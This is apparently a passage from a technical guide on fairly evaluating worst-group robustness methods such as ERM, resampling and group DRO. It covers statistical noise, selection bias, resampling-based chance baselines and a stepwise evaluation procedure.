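A fair comparison also gives each method the same tuning effort. Idrissi and colleagues found that Just Train Twice beat ERM by only 0.6 points on average, although in its original paper it had closed most of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Giving each method the same number of trials is not perfectly fair, because Just Train Twice has six settings to tune and ERM has four, but it is much fairer than comparing a new method with someone else's ERM results.

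Combining published numbers in one table can create a gap between methods. Qiao and colleagues list resampling figures that match those of Idrissi and colleagues next to group DRO figures that match those of Sagawa and colleagues, which gives group DRO a lead of 3.8 points on Waterbirds. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods in the same way, group DRO was half a point behind resampling.

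Results also vary between runs with identical settings. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.4 points for group DRO and 1.1 for discarding. With five runs each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so discarding's 2-point lead could easily be chance. If both methods had a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a real 2-point difference 80% of the time would take about 35 runs per method.

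Every report should include average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5. Whether that is a good trade depends on the application.

### Noise in worst-group accuracy

An accuracy of 90% measured on $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/n}$, which is 4 points for 56 examples and 2 points for 225. The usual interval of two standard errors on each side of the estimate is unreliable for small groups with high accuracy. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing performance across groups, uses the Wilson interval instead and lets users exclude groups below a minimum size. If a model gets 50 of 56 examples right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 79% to 95%.

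Taking the minimum over groups biases the measured worst-group accuracy downward. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of four groups, with 56 test examples per group. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 86%. With ten such groups it will average about 83%, although the model is no worse. The bias is small when one group is clearly the worst, because that group then has the lowest score almost every time.

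Choosing the model with the best validation score biases that score upward. If 50 models each had a true accuracy of 90% on a group with 56 validation examples, and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 98%. Models tested on the same examples tend to make some of the same errors, so the real bias is smaller, but the chosen model's validation score is still too high to report as its accuracy. A fair estimate requires a separate test set.

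Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured both effects for language-model prompts. They compared an initial prompt with many alternatives, some written by automatic optimisers, and asked how large a gain the best alternative would show by chance. The same calculation works for a set of trained models:

1. Score the baseline and all the candidates on the same test examples.
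2. Draw a new test set from those examples with replacement, separately for each combination of group and class, and compute every candidate's gain in worst-group accuracy. Repeat this several thousand times.
3. Subtract each candidate's original gain from its resampled gains, so that they centre on zero, as they would if no candidate were better than the baseline.
4. In each resample, record the largest of these centred gains. Their average is the chance baseline, and their 95th percentile is the gain that a real improvement should exceed.

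Marchenko and Somov used the average accuracy over the two classes within each group. Their results, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Candidates | Best observed gain | Chance baseline | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| MultiNLI (ten genres as groups) | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Only the MultiNLI gain is larger than chance would explain. On CivilComments, the worst group in the full test set remained the worst in fewer than half of the resamples. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* reports similar instability. When each of four groups had its own threshold, the group that most often scored lowest did so in only 30–41% of the paper's evaluations.

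Worst-group accuracy can also hide a real improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was within the noise. The gain in worst-group accuracy can never exceed the gain on the group that was worst at the start, so reporting both gains shows whether this has happened.

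Checking the result over more groups requires more test data. When Marchenko and Somov split the same MultiNLI test examples into ten random groups, the number of significant gains among 22 optimised prompts fell from 17 to zero, although the predictions had not changed.

Some researchers choose models by their losses on several of the worst groups instead of only the worst. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, rank the groups from highest loss to lowest and add up the first $k$ losses, dividing the loss in position $i$ by $\log_2(i+1)$. With $k=2$, a model with losses of 1.05 and 0.3 scores 1.24, which is better than the 1.57 of a model with losses of 1.0 and 0.9, although the second model has the lower worst-group loss. Such scores are less noisy, but Marchenko and Somov found that their own smoothed versions of minimum accuracy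 ranked prompts almost exactly as average accuracy did. Smoothing may therefore remove the intended focus on the worst group.

Resampling the test set does not capture differences between training runs. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* (2021) accounts for both test-set sampling and differences between runs by drawing 1,000 resamples of the test set for each of five trained models and finding the worst group again in each resample. The interval covers the middle 95% of the pooled results. When several groups nearly tie, this interval is somewhat too low, because each resample again takes the minimum of noisy values.

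*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group DRO model's parameter estimates may not follow a normal distribution, even with large samples, when the groups are so alike that the weights are unstable or when one group takes nearly all the weight. Ordinary confidence intervals and the standard bootstrap can then fail, so the paper proposes a method based on random perturbations. This is relevant to any claim that a particular input matters to the model.

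### A procedure, from cheapest to most complex

1. **Decide on the target.** If the deployment mixture is known, use importance weights and judge the model by its average accuracy on that mixture. Continue only if the aim is the worst group.
2. **Label validation and test data first.** Compute the standard error for the smallest group. If it is larger than the gain that would matter in practice, collect more examples of that group before comparing any methods.
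3. **Tune ERM properly.** Choose its settings and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, or by worst-class accuracy if there are no group labels. Record the number of trials, and give every later method the same number.
4. **Retrain the last layer** of the ERM model on held-out data with balanced groups. Hill and colleagues note that this achieves much of the benefit of fine-tuning the whole network.
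5. **Balance the training data.** Start by discarding examples until the groups have equal sizes, which depends least on regularisation. In the tests by Idrissi and colleagues, this method lost only 1.5 points without strong regularisation or early stopping, while group DRO lost 10.3. Then try resampling with early stopping. Without group labels in training, resample the classes equally.
6. **Try one or two milder mixtures,** such as the halfway point between equal shares and the training shares. This matters most when the shortcut affects only a small part of the data.
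7. **Use group DRO if a clear gap remains.** The strongest sign that it could help is a balanced model whose training loss is still much higher on one group than on the others. If the training loss is close to zero on every group, add regularisation first. Use balanced batches and log the group weights to catch instability.
8. **Check whether the updating mattered.** Average the group weights over the group DRO run and train a new model with those weights fixed. If it does as well, the benefit came from the mixture, and the fixed version is easier to reproduce.
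9. **Open the test set once.** Report the accuracy of every group, the average accuracy, the gain on the group that was worst under ERM, and the spread over several seeds. Compare the best gain with its chance baseline. If several methods are within the noise of one another, deploy the simplest.
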